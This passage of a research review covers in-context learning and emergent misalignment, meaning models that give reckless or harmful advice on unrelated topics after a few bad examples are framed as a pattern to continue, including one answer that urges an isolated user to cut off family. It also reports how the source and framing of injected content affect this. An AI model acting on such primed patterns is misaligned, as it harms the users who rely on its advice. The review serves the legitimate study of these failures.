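Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. This suggests that the labels' usual meanings keep some influence, at least over the prompt lengths those models could handle.

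Newer studies disagree about small models, largely because they use different numbers of examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn swapped labels from the prompt. His main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. More usefully, the paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed the swapped labels on about 52% of film reviews after eight examples. It was right more than 92% of the time with ordinary labels, so eight examples were enough to change many of its answers.

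Bigelow and colleagues gave the same model financial news with its three sentiment labels rearranged. The model learned the new labels but needed many more examples than it had for the personas. Their formula also predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.96. Eight examples may therefore be too few to reach the upper part of the curve.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights can learn swapped labels. Some of these are *state-space models*, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier positions, and others combine this summary with attention. A model's size may affect how many examples it needs more than whether it can learn the new labels.

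### Broad misalignment from a few examples

In the persona and label experiments, the final question resembles the examples. Afonin and colleagues found that examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, a term first used for a similar effect of fine-tuning.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on the way a prompt presents the examples. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most about other subjects. The same advice was presented either as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue or as documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers for coherence and misalignment.

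Across ten sets of examples, the model gave coherent but misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the advice appeared as documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. The difference was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. Human raters who did not know which version had produced an answer found a similar difference.

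Susceptibility varied greatly between models. After financial advice, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers per condition, the test could have missed a rate of several percent.

More examples did not always have more effect. Using one set of examples per subject, Liu and colleagues measured these rates in Gemini:

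| Misaligned answers (%) by number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

The belief-dynamics curve can't fit the fall in the first row, because it never falls when the examples support the behaviour. Refusals became more common in longer prompts, so more examples may have made the model more likely to recognize the pattern as harmful. Since there was only one set of examples, the fall could also come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. Still, a forecast that considers only two behaviours will fail if a third, such as refusing, takes over.

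Misalignment seems to spread differently after fine-tuning than after prompting. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, distance and misbehaviour had an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model. Distance made no difference when they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, so a forecast that works for fine-tuning may fail for prompts.

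### Whether a good fit reveals the mechanism

A curve can predict behaviour accurately without describing how the model produces it. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because curves with no Bayesian basis fit real models equally well. In the swapped-label experiments, transformers and state-space models had similar learning curves despite their different designs. Aswadi and colleagues point out that even identical predictions can come from different beliefs.

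The steering results seem more informative because they involve an intervention, but almost any model would show part of the pattern. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between two logits, and a small change to the residual stream usually shifts this difference roughly in proportion. An S-shaped response to steering is therefore weak evidence of a belief. The shift also stays about the same as the prompt grows, which is more surprising, although Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would carry out such an update.

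Fitted parameters can also be misleading. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the graph-tracing task and found that Llama-3.1-8B needed more context for a grid than for a ring. They interpreted this as a bias against complex structures, which they say copying would not produce. But they estimated the complexity penalty from only two graphs, so any extra delay for the grid would look like a penalty. Copying could also cause that delay, because the grid has 48 possible steps and the ring only 32, and a step must appear in the context before Llama can copy it.

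### Long agent sessions

An AI agent may work for hours, with a context full of instructions, code, error messages and its own earlier actions. There is no obvious way to count the examples in such a session, and they do not all point the same way. The likelihood behind the belief-dynamics formula suggests an extension to mixed evidence:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{-\alpha}\,(N_{\text{for}} - N_{\text{against}}).$$

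With the earlier numbers, 80 examples of a behaviour make it 95% likely, and 20 examples of the opposite then bring it back to 50%. Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts in which every example supported the behaviour, so the drop back to 50% remains a guess. The forecast is also the same whatever order the examples come in, whereas order often affects what language models do.

The formula also doesn't account for where a piece of text came from. Liu and colleagues placed eight pieces of bad advice either in the model's own earlier replies or in the output of a software tool. With either placement alone, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned. When the user also asked the model to continue the earlier pattern, Gemini's rate rose to 45–52% for both sources. Grok's rate reached 35% when the bad advice in its own replies was financial and 19% when it was about sports, but stayed below 2%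 when the advice came from a tool.

In a more realistic test, Gemini received search results containing both good and bad advice. About a quarter of the financial documents and nearly half of the sports documents were harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, the model gave unsafe answers about the same subject 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports. When the prompt asked the model to follow the documents' example, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The number of harmful documents was the same under both prompts, so a forecast based on that number alone would have missed the difference.

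In a related test, a system message describing the material as untrusted evidence eliminated misaligned answers, with none among the 105 answers in each condition. But the chat histories in these experiments contained only eight exchanges, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. So the experiments cannot show whether an agent's own mistakes gradually become a pattern that it continues, or whether later corrections are enough to stop it.
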